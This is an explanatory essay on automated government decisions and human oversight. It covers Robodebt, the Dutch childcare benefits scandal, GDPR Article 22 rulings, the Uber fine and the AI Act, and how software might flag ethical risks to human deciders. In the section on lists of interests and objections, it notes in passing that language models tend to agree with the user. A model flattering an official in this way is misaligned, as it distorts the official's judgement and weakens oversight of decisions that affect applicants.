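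The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated who was responsible for the scheme and traced how officials set aside concerns about its legality. The department developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel the debts based on averaging.

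The software applied a fixed rule that people had chosen and kept using, so this wasn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Holding those people accountable was still difficult. The commission recommended changing the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Compensation couldn't repair all the harm either. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recount mothers' testimony that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

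### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people took part in the decisions much more directly. The tax authority used risk profiles to help choose which parents' childcare benefits to check, and treated nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined files, stopped payments and demanded money back.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €20,000 but couldn't prove a €300 payment could owe the full €20,000. This rule, which no algorithm had chosen, fails any sensible form of balancing.

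*Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Parents could appeal to a human judge, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

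As with Robodebt, the harm went beyond money. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that more than 2,000 children were taken into care, though this figure may include children who would have been taken into care without the scandal. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Mark Rutte, whose government had resigned over the scandal, won the next election and returned as prime minister.

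Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling looks objective, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable and for victims to seek redress. It calls for governments to ban the practice in social security. A ban would have removed a discriminatory way of selecting Dutch parents, but the tax authority could still have demanded €20,000 over a missing receipt.

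### Was a human decision missing?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer who thought the commission's key message was that "there should have been a human in the loop". A caseworker with the woman's payslips could have seen that she earned her income before she claimed benefits. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission itself criticised the system's rigidity and said that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre".

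But a caseworker whose managers told her to average everyone's income would have raised the same debts, only more slowly. The Dutch officials and judges also applied a disastrous rule for years. A human decision helps when the person can question the rule, or at least refuse to apply it where it makes no sense.

Australians could challenge their debts, but the process worked badly. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debts, so recipients couldn't tell whether they were wrong. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the department went on sending the same letters to others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme continued.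 Carney made some of those decisions as a tribunal member in 2017.

Many of the commission's recommendations address this failure. It wanted the department to stop collecting disputed debts, unless the law expressly allowed it, and to tell senior officials about important tribunal cases. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings and that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions. Carney thinks Australia has since restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes, but has done too little to prevent harm on this scale.

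The two scandals are therefore stronger evidence that people need a working way to challenge decisions and have them put right than that a human should make every decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that this right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and that the law should find other ways to protect human agency.

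A right to contest a decision is least useful to people who are too ill, frightened or confused to reply to a letter, and Robodebt affected many such people. They depend on someone else's successful challenge. If the department had been required to suspend income averaging for everyone, or get a binding court ruling, as soon as the tribunal rejected the method in one case, people who never appealed could have been protected too.

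## When does the law require a human to decide?

Someone who received a Robodebt letter had to object before a person looked at her payslips. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead forbids organisations to leave serious decisions about people to software alone, whether or not anyone complains. The ban has exceptions, and where one applies, an organisation may let software decide and bring in a human only if the person affected asks for one.

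### Article 22 and its exceptions

The ban in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree. A refusal of welfare has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that affects a person to a similar degree.

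The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although its text describes a person's right. The court said an organisation can break it even if the person affected never invokes it. This helps people who are too ill or frightened to object.

Three exceptions allow software to decide alone:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
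- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A city that pays welfare would normally need a law authorising the automated decision, because it has no commercial contract with applicants and their consent means little if they can't get the money without giving it. The preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise, so a national parliament could let software select applicants for investigation.

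An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is less specific about the safeguards required when a law authorises the decision, but the CJEU held that they must include the same three rights. The organisation must also use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects.

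The rules are stricter for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These decisions need explicit consent or a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest. Nationality, sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, but equal-treatment law may still forbid a city from using them.

### When a score counts as the decision

The 2023 case was about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

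The CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR can cover SCHUFA's credit scoring, even though banks make the lending decisions. The article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

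The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender couldn't have given her one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German statute on credit scores provided a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the statute regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies create them.

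The ruling makes it harder for a city to rely on calling a score "advice". In Amsterdam, an employee checked each application that Smart Check had flagged before anyone investigated it. If she had sent 98 of every 100 on for investigation, a judge could well have concluded that the city drew strongly on the score. That conclusion would be hard to argue for if she had dropped 40 of every 100. The CJEU gave no percentage, and most real cases will fall between "almost all" and half.

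SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a city that runs its own software holds both the score and the file, so the applicant knows whom to ask. A court might then focus less on the score and more on whether the employee's check was real.

A test based on how closely people follow a score can produce odd results. Article 22 may apply to an accurate score because officials follow it nearly every time, but not to an inaccurate one that they often ignore. A manager could also avoid the ban by telling staff to overrule the software more often, which may add more mistakes than it removes. The test makes more sense as a rule about power. If a score all but determines whether someone gets a loan, whoever produces it should have the same duties to that person as a decision-maker, however accurate the score is.

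### An explanation the person can use

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what an organisation must tell someone who wants to contest an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. It did tell her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

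An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

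The CJEU held instead that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The agency also can't avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated. It might meet the standard by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

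An explanation for a welfare applicant could be one sentence: "If you had reported one address instead of two, the system would not have flagged your application." She could reply that the second address belongs to a relative who looks after her children. A printout of the model's weights would be far more complete, but it probably wouldn't prompt her to mention the relative.

An explanation of this kind can be true but incomplete. Suppose, for simplicity, that each fact adds a fixed amount to the score and that the city investigates anyone above 0.56. An applicant scores 0.61, of which her second address contributed 0.08 and an earlier spell on benefits contributed 0.06. Without the address she would have scored 0.53, and without the earlier benefits 0.55, so either change would have spared her the investigation. If the city mentions only the address, she won't learn that her earlier benefits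 also counted, which she might have challenged as unfair. Because the Court insists on the principles "actually applied", she can argue that the city should tell her about both.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the right to an explanation. If a company says an explanation would reveal protected information, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the company's interests against the person's.

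People have this right only when the decision was automated. If an official really makes the decision herself, the applicant has to rely on other rules, such as a public body's general duty to give reasons. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people ask what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affected them, even if a human made it.

### The fine on Uber

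On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on the ride-hailing company Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the authority's statement. Uber's software automatically suspended a driver's account when it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while suspended. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently.

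The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A person might, for example, interpret a detour differently than a program would, because the driver may have been avoiding an accident or doing what the passenger asked.

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case because it began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), gives the legal ground as the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at them first. By that standard, an appeal to a human after the account was closed would not have been enough.

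Uber disputes the decision, as Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, deactivations for other reasons, and other years. The conduct in the case ran from 2018 to 2022, and the authority accepts that Uber has since stopped it.

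The number 126 also supports the other side's case, because it amounts to only about one driver every three days across Europe. If software did make those decisions, as the authority found, Uber could have had a person read each file at almost no cost, so it would be hard to argue that automation was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

This point could soon matter less. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that, under the proposed text, a company could let software decide alone even if a human could have made the same decision.

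The same article reports that Uber has appealed, and that its appeals against fines of €10 million and €290 million from the same authority are still open. The latest fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Close to 40% of the money European regulators have announced in GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge, so Uber's final fine may be much lower. The drivers would receive none of it, but a Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

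In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority also argued that human reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it. A physician who signs refusals of nursing care without reading the notes, as one at NaviHealth reportedly did, would not meet this standard.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person, whatever software produced it. The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and puts many of its duties on the companies that develop them. Under its Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use.

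The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 14 also requires developers to help users stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

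These duties don't require a human to decide every case. A city could have a supervisor who watches Smart Check's results, investigates odd patterns and can switch it off, but doesn't read each application. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, however, the AI Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

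High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and assessing whether people qualify for public benefits. A program that only selects applications for investigation fits less clearly, since someone else decides on the benefit later. A city could argue that such a program doesn't assess eligibility, though an applicant could answer that the investigation exists only to find out whether she is eligible.

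The AI Act's preamble also excludes from its definition of AI any program that only carries out rules written by people, which probably describes Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion. A scheme like Robodebt in an EU country could therefore make unlawful automated decisions without counting as an AI system.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. Until then, the requirement for human involvement comes mainly from Article 22.

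### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. For most automated decisions, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions, only an ordinary legal ground for using the data, which a council carrying out its public duties will usually have. They must also tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

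The UK Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, discusses the phrase in its 2026 guidance. Guidance shows how a regulator will read the law, but the courts can read it differently.

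The table compares how the two systems would treat a city's welfare software, assuming that it uses no sensitive data.

| What the city does | EU (Article 22) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses an application and nobody looks at it | Forbidden unless a law authorises it, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Software gives a score and an official almost always follows it | The score may itself be an automated decision | Depends on whether the official's part is meaningful |
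| Software gives a score, and an official phones the applicant and makes up her own mind | Outside the ban | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

The difference is largest in the first row. An EU country needs a law before the city starts, so its legislators can refuse or attach conditions. A British council could start under its existing powers, and an applicant would see a human only if she asked.

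The British approach has some merit, because most people whose applications a program approves don't need an official and may get their money sooner without one. Staff could spend the time they save on applicants who object. But this relies on people knowing that they can object, and those who don't know are unlikely to have lawyers. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

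In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent handling a welfare claim might request a document, record that it never arrived, suspend the payment and close the file. Under EU law, a court would have to decide which of those steps significantly affected the claimant, and the suspension plainly did. The Emirates' 2021 federal data protection law gives people a right to object to some automated decisions, but it doesn't cover personal data that government bodies hold.

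### When a court judges the whole system

Article 22 and the British rules deal mainly with decisions about individuals. A court can also ask whether a government should run a system at all, as The Hague District Court did in February 2020 with SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system.

The court relied on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people from disproportionate intrusion whether a program or an official is responsible. It therefore didn't need to decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it left that question open. The organisations that sued also didn't have to find someone whom the software had wrongly reported.

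The judges held that a government that uses new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between its benefits and the intrusion into people's lives. The SyRI legislation failed that standard because of the secrecy and the lack of independent review, and the court declared that it had no binding force. The state did not appeal.

A ruling like this protects everyone at once, including people who would never have learned that the system had flagged them. It is also slow to arrive, since the legislation dated from 2014. The court accepted that the government may use technology to find fraud, and its decision depended more on what the state had failed to show than on weighing fraud against privacy. A similar system with an open risk model and an independent check on each project might have been upheld, but the judges would then have had to do that harder weighing.

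SyRI also shows the limits of human involvement. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the software's matches before anyone received a risk report, and officials had to investigate before they changed a benefit. These people could stop a bad report, but they couldn't tell the public how the model worked or reduce the amount of data it combined.

A right to a human decision would have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal even less. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement require, at most, the involvement of a person who can change the result, and many of those parents had already dealt with several such people.

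## How can a system flag an ethical risk without deciding it?

A person with the power to change a decision still has to notice that something may be wrong with it. Software can help by flagging a case or pattern that needs ethical judgement and leaving the judgement to someone else. Alice Jeffries, who works for a company that screens job applicants, gives the example of software finding two dates in someone's employment history that don't match. This may only be because a payroll date differs from the last working day, so somebody has to find out the reason and then decide whether the difference matters.

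A welfare office could use at least five kinds of flag.

| Flag | Input | Trigger | Output | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity between groups | Results for each group | The gap exceeds a set size | The gap, overall and within subgroups | Whether there is a good reason for it |
| Like cases decided differently | A draft decision and past decisions | The draft is far from the usual result | The similar cases and their results | Whether this case really differs |
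| Missing step | The written reasons | No sign of a milder measure | The gap in the reasoning | Whether a milder measure would do |
| Doubt or disagreement | Answers from one or more models | Low confidence or conflicting answers | The case goes to a person | The case itself |
| Interests and objections | The file and the proposed decision | Every case of a chosen type | A list of people affected and counter-arguments | Which of them matter, and how much |

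### A disparity between groups

Although Wachter and colleagues think nobody can automate fairness under EU equality law, they want software to provide an "early warning system" for discrimination. The statistic they recommend, conditional demographic disparity, starts from two shares. One is the group's share of the people who got the bad outcome, and the other is its share of the people who didn't. For a fraud check:

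disparity = group's share of people selected − group's share of people not selected

The conditional version repeats this calculation within subgroups, such as self-employed people and everyone else. It then averages the results, giving larger subgroups more weight. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*, a guide to Amazon's version of the metric, uses this formula, where d₁ is the disparity in the first subgroup and n₁ is the number of people in it:

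conditional disparity = (n₁ × d₁ + n₂ × d₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

In the earlier two-group example, the city selected 240 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 120 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose it now separates the applicants by work status.

| | Selected in A | Selected in B | A's share of selected | A's share of not selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 240 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 66.7% | 46.3% | 0.20 |
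| Self-employed | 200 of 500 | 80 of 200 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 40 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 50.0% | 37.7% | 0.12 |

The disparity is 0 among the 700 self-employed applicants and 0.123 among the other 1,300, so the weighted average is 0.08. The city selects 40% of self-employed people in both groups, but group A contains more of them. The remaining gap is entirely among the other applicants, where the city selects 8% of group A and 5% of group B, and an official who saw only the average couldn't tell that.

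The calculation can't determine whether work status is a legitimate reason to select more people. The city might argue that self-employed people's income changes from month to month and is harder to check. An applicant might reply that many people in group A work for themselves because employers won't hire them, so the city is adding suspicion to a disadvantage they already had. Someone who accepts the city's reason could still think it justifies a request for invoices but not a home visit.

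The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, but researchers found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In figures for six departments that Wachter and colleagues analyse, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. After weighting by department, the shares were 40% and 42%. This is good evidence against the claim that admissions staff preferred men, but it doesn't show why the departments that women chose had so few places, or whether the university should have given those departments more.

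Whoever chooses the subgroups can influence the result. Suppose the city investigated group A too often in the past, and now separates applicants by whether it has investigated them before. The disparity might disappear, because the old bias would count as an explanation for the new one. The flag should therefore show the figures before and after the split, and who chose the subgroups.

Tools can also use the same metric name for different calculations. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses this name for a formula that averages over the protected groups instead of the subgroups. In the example, group A's disparity is +0.20 and group B's is −0.20, so with 1,000 people in each group, the result is zero. A warning based on that formula would never go off when the two groups were the same size. According to AWS's *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)*, the toolkit that offers Amazon's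 version closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, so a city that starts now has more reason to check the formula it uses.

If software tests every combination of age, sex, nationality and work status, some combinations will show a gap by chance. Wachter and colleagues would test a group on its own only if someone had reason to suspect bias before looking at the data. They also want reports to give the size of a gap, because in a system that affects millions of people even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

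Somebody must also decide how large a gap sets off the flag, and this choice can favour one side. European courts have sometimes relied on a test that Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. It finds a problem only if the protected group makes up more than half of the people who lose out and less than half of those who don't. The smaller a minority is, the less this test protects it. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and one of its decisions harms 10 of each. Black employees are exactly half of those harmed, so the test finds no problem, even though the decision harmed every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

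Any threshold reflects a value choice, so the city should make that choice visible. The council could vote on the threshold, publish its reasons and ask for a list of the gaps that fell just below it. With Canada's impact levels, anyone can at least look up the score that brings in an expert.

### Like cases decided differently

The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some Chinese courts were trying to develop, which would flag judgments that differed significantly from those in similar cases. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese paper on AI-assisted judging, shows how such a warning can work. The researchers used 460,486 published judgments and a neural network to predict sentences, then measured how far the real sentences departed from the predictions. Deviations were most common in cases of dealing in obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating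 funds. Legal experts checked whether the software had correctly identified two of the flagged cases, but two cases are far too few to show how often such flags are right.

A judge may depart from the software's predicted sentence because she is too harsh, or because the case has a feature that the software doesn't take into account. Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, argues that no two criminal cases are identical and that some differences in sentencing are reasonable because they do more justice to the particular case. A deviation is therefore a reason to review the sentence, but doesn't by itself show that the sentence is unfair.

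A pattern over many cases is better evidence than one unusual decision. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' practice, a few departed from it significantly, and even fewer did so for several offences. Wu would concentrate on those few. A welfare office could similarly flag a caseworker whose results differ from her colleagues' over 200 files, but not for a single unusual decision.

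The usual result may be wrong. During Robodebt, a flag that compared tribunal rulings with the department's decisions would have picked out the tribunal members who correctly applied the law by rejecting income averaging.

In China, alerts can make it harder for judges to depart from the usual result, as well as prompting a second look. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe alerts that appear when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some systems automatically propose a correction. Judges who want to reach a different result must first justify it to the court's leaders, which Luo regards as a presumption against independent reasoning. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move from people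 watching people to algorithms watching people.

China's top judge affirmed in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports. A judge who accepts a bad correction is therefore responsible for it, even though, if Luo's account is right, the procedure makes it easier to accept a correction than to refuse one. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, also worries that technical assistance could turn into control, and points out that an accurately predicted sentence need not be just.

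Nobody seems to have published how often these alerts are right or how often judges change a draft because of one. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) found that the data behind Chinese courts' monitoring were incomplete and that the algorithms were often untested. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) reports that, in data from Shanghai's prosecution service, cases took 23% less time with AI assistance. It adds that prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence while negotiating a guilty plea, so the time saved could come from less clerical work or from defendants giving in sooner.

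It also matters who receives the flag. Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, argues that digital supervision keeps judges constantly visible to their superiors and encourages uniformity of form. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, contrast China, where transparency about AI lets supervisors see what judges are doing, with common-law countries, where it lets the parties challenge a decision. A welfare office could show the flag to the caseworker before she decides and keep it on file, where the applicant could read it and use it in an appeal.

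The same data can also inform a judge without any alert. Cai (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, describes systems in Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and several other countries that let judges search for the most similar past cases and see how the sentences were distributed before choosing a sentence themselves. Joshua Divine, writing about American courts, proposes that appeal judges use sentencing data instead. He wants to reduce the differences between judges' sentences without returning to the old mandatory guidelines, which required the same sentence for unlike cases.

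### A missing step in the reasoning

The proportionality test has recognised steps, so software might be able to check whether an official has gone through them, but it would first have to find them in the text. Lüders and Stohlmann (2024), in *Classifying proportionality*, built a dataset of 54,929 labelled sentences from 300 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They trained several models to predict whether a sentence contained a proportionality argument. The best one classified 90.5% of sentences correctly, but no model found more than half of the sentences that contained such an argument.

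These two figures are compatible because most sentences in a judgment don't contain a proportionality argument. If one in ten did, a program that never found any would still be right 90% of the time.

The court's writing makes the task hard. In one case, about the qualifications people needed to submit building plans in Hesse, the court calls the rule suitable and necessary in a single sentence, then does the balancing in five later sentences without naming it. Elsewhere it leaves steps out or merges them. Its proportionality tests range from one sentence to more than 300.

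Software this unreliable would produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a city has 1,000 written decisions, and 900 discuss a milder measure in a single sentence. If the software missed half of those sentences, it would wrongly flag 450 decisions along with the 100 that never discussed a milder measure. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Newer language models may do better at finding arguments. The experiment also tested only whether a sentence involved proportionality, not which step it belonged to.

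A more serious problem, which better detection wouldn't solve, is that an official can write down a step without carrying it out. Lüders and Stohlmann found that one-sentence tests often just state that a measure is proportionate. An official could likewise write "no milder measure was available" without considering any, and software that looked for the step would find it.

The city could avoid most of the difficulty with a form that asks officials to name a milder measure and explain what happened when someone tried it, or why nobody did. Software can detect an empty box without understanding the file. It can also detect that an official has pasted the same explanation into 300 files, which suggests a missing step more strongly than any single sentence does.

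### Doubt and disagreement

Software that handles simple cases alone can refer doubtful ones to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise patterns, showed in 1970 that the best cut-off depends on what mistakes and referrals cost. In its simplest form, the rule is to refer a case if:

chance that the software is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

If a review costs €30 and the city values the harm of wrongly refusing a benefit at €600, it should send a reviewer every refusal with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If it values the harm at €150, the cut-off rises to 20%. These cut-offs are right only if the reviewer is always right. If she would be wrong in 10% of the cases she received, the cut-off at €600 would rise to 15%. An engineer could set the cut-off without asking anyone, although it depends on how much the city thinks a wrong refusal hurts a family.

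The rule also works only if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the refusals it rates as 95% certain are right. The software may have little data on a small migrant community and refer applications from that community more often. Those applicants might then get more careful decisions, or just wait longer for their money.

Confidence in a calculation also doesn't show whether anyone should have made it. Robodebt's income averaging gave the same answer every time, so a low-confidence flag would not have appeared on any of those debts.

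Another method is to put the same case to several models and refer it to a person if their answers differ. However, models can agree because they share the same mistakes. If three models each gave bad advice in 10% of cases and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If they had all learned the same mistakes, they would be wrong together in 100 cases in 1,000, and none of those cases would be flagged. This method would also miss questions on which people disagree but the models agree, such as the fee for a permit to demonstrate.

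### A list of interests and objections

A language model can read a file and a proposed decision, then list who would be affected and what they might object to. For an unannounced home visit, the list might include the applicant's children, the relative who lives at her second address and the residents whose taxes pay for wrongful claims. One objection might be that a letter could settle the matter.

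The official should get the list before she tells the model what she thinks, because models tend to agree with the user. The model shouldn't rank the items or add a recommendation, since ranking interests by importance is already part of balancing. Readers may still take the first item for the most important, so the city could shuffle the order.

The length of the list is harder to get right. A model can nearly always list one more person who might be affected, and nobody will read 40 items before every letter. A limit of five makes the list usable, but the model then selects which interests the official is most likely to overlook. The city could let officials ask for more items, and it could check what the first five tend to leave out.

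The model also has only the information in the file, so some items work better as questions, such as "Does anyone else live at the second address?" An official can find the answer with one phone call.

The city could test these lists without agreeing on the right decision. It could collect 100 old cases in which an appeal revealed something that officials had missed, give the model the original files and count how often its list included the missing point. Officials could also mark the items they found irrelevant. A model that catches 70 of the missing points with two irrelevant items per list is useful, but one that catches 75 with 20 irrelevant items per list probably isn't, because officials will stop reading.

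### Alert fatigue

People who see many unhelpful warnings may stop reading them, including the few that matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. In hospitals, for example, software can warn a doctor who is prescribing a drug about an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

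Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, while the rest may have put patients at risk. The override rate alone doesn't show which overrides were appropriate, so a high rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless.

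Flags for rare ethical problems are likely to have the same difficulty. Suppose 20 of a city's 1,000 decisions contain a serious problem, and the software catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It then raises 116 flags, 98 of them false. An official who finds that about five in six flags are false may well start dismissing them without checking, including the correct ones.

In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that sorted its alerts by severity with one that didn't. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. But the first hospital's software also blocked the prescription when it raised one of these alerts, so the block explains part of the difference. A hospital can justify a block when two drugs are known to be dangerous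 together. Ethical questions are rarely that clear, and software that could block a decision on ethical grounds would be making the decision.

A welfare office could still use severity to decide when to interrupt an official. It might do so only before an unannounced visit or a stopped payment, and put smaller disparities in a monthly report. It should also remove warnings that nobody finds useful, but someone should first read a sample of the overridden ones, because tired staff may have overridden a good warning.

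### When there is no flag

A file without a warning may still have a problem that nobody set the software to look for, as when Amsterdam's bias analysis left out parents. An official who gets a warning about some files may overlook this and assume that the others are fine.

A green tick encourages people to assume that the system is fair. The software could instead display what it checked and what it didn't, for example: "No disparity above 0.10 by sex or nationality. Not checked: parents, disabled applicants." This is less satisfying to read than "passed", but it shows an official or a journalist what to look at next.

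The office also needs people to read some files that the software didn't flag. Suppose the software leaves 9,000 files unflagged, and an official reads 150 of them at random and finds no serious problem. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 2% of the files, or about 180, could still contain one. If the problems are serious enough, the office may want to read more.

### What a flag should carry

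The table shows what a flag about work status could contain.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The city selected 240 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 120 of 1,000 in group B. The disparity is 0.20 before the split by work status and 0.08 after it. Of the 280 self-employed people selected, 200 belong to group A. |
| Open question | Is self-employment a good enough reason to investigate 40% of these applicants, given who they are? |
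| Named decider | The head of the welfare department, who must answer by 1 March |
| Recorded reason | Her decision and her grounds for it, which the council and applicants can read |
| No power to approve | The software can't close the flag or mark the selection method as fair. |

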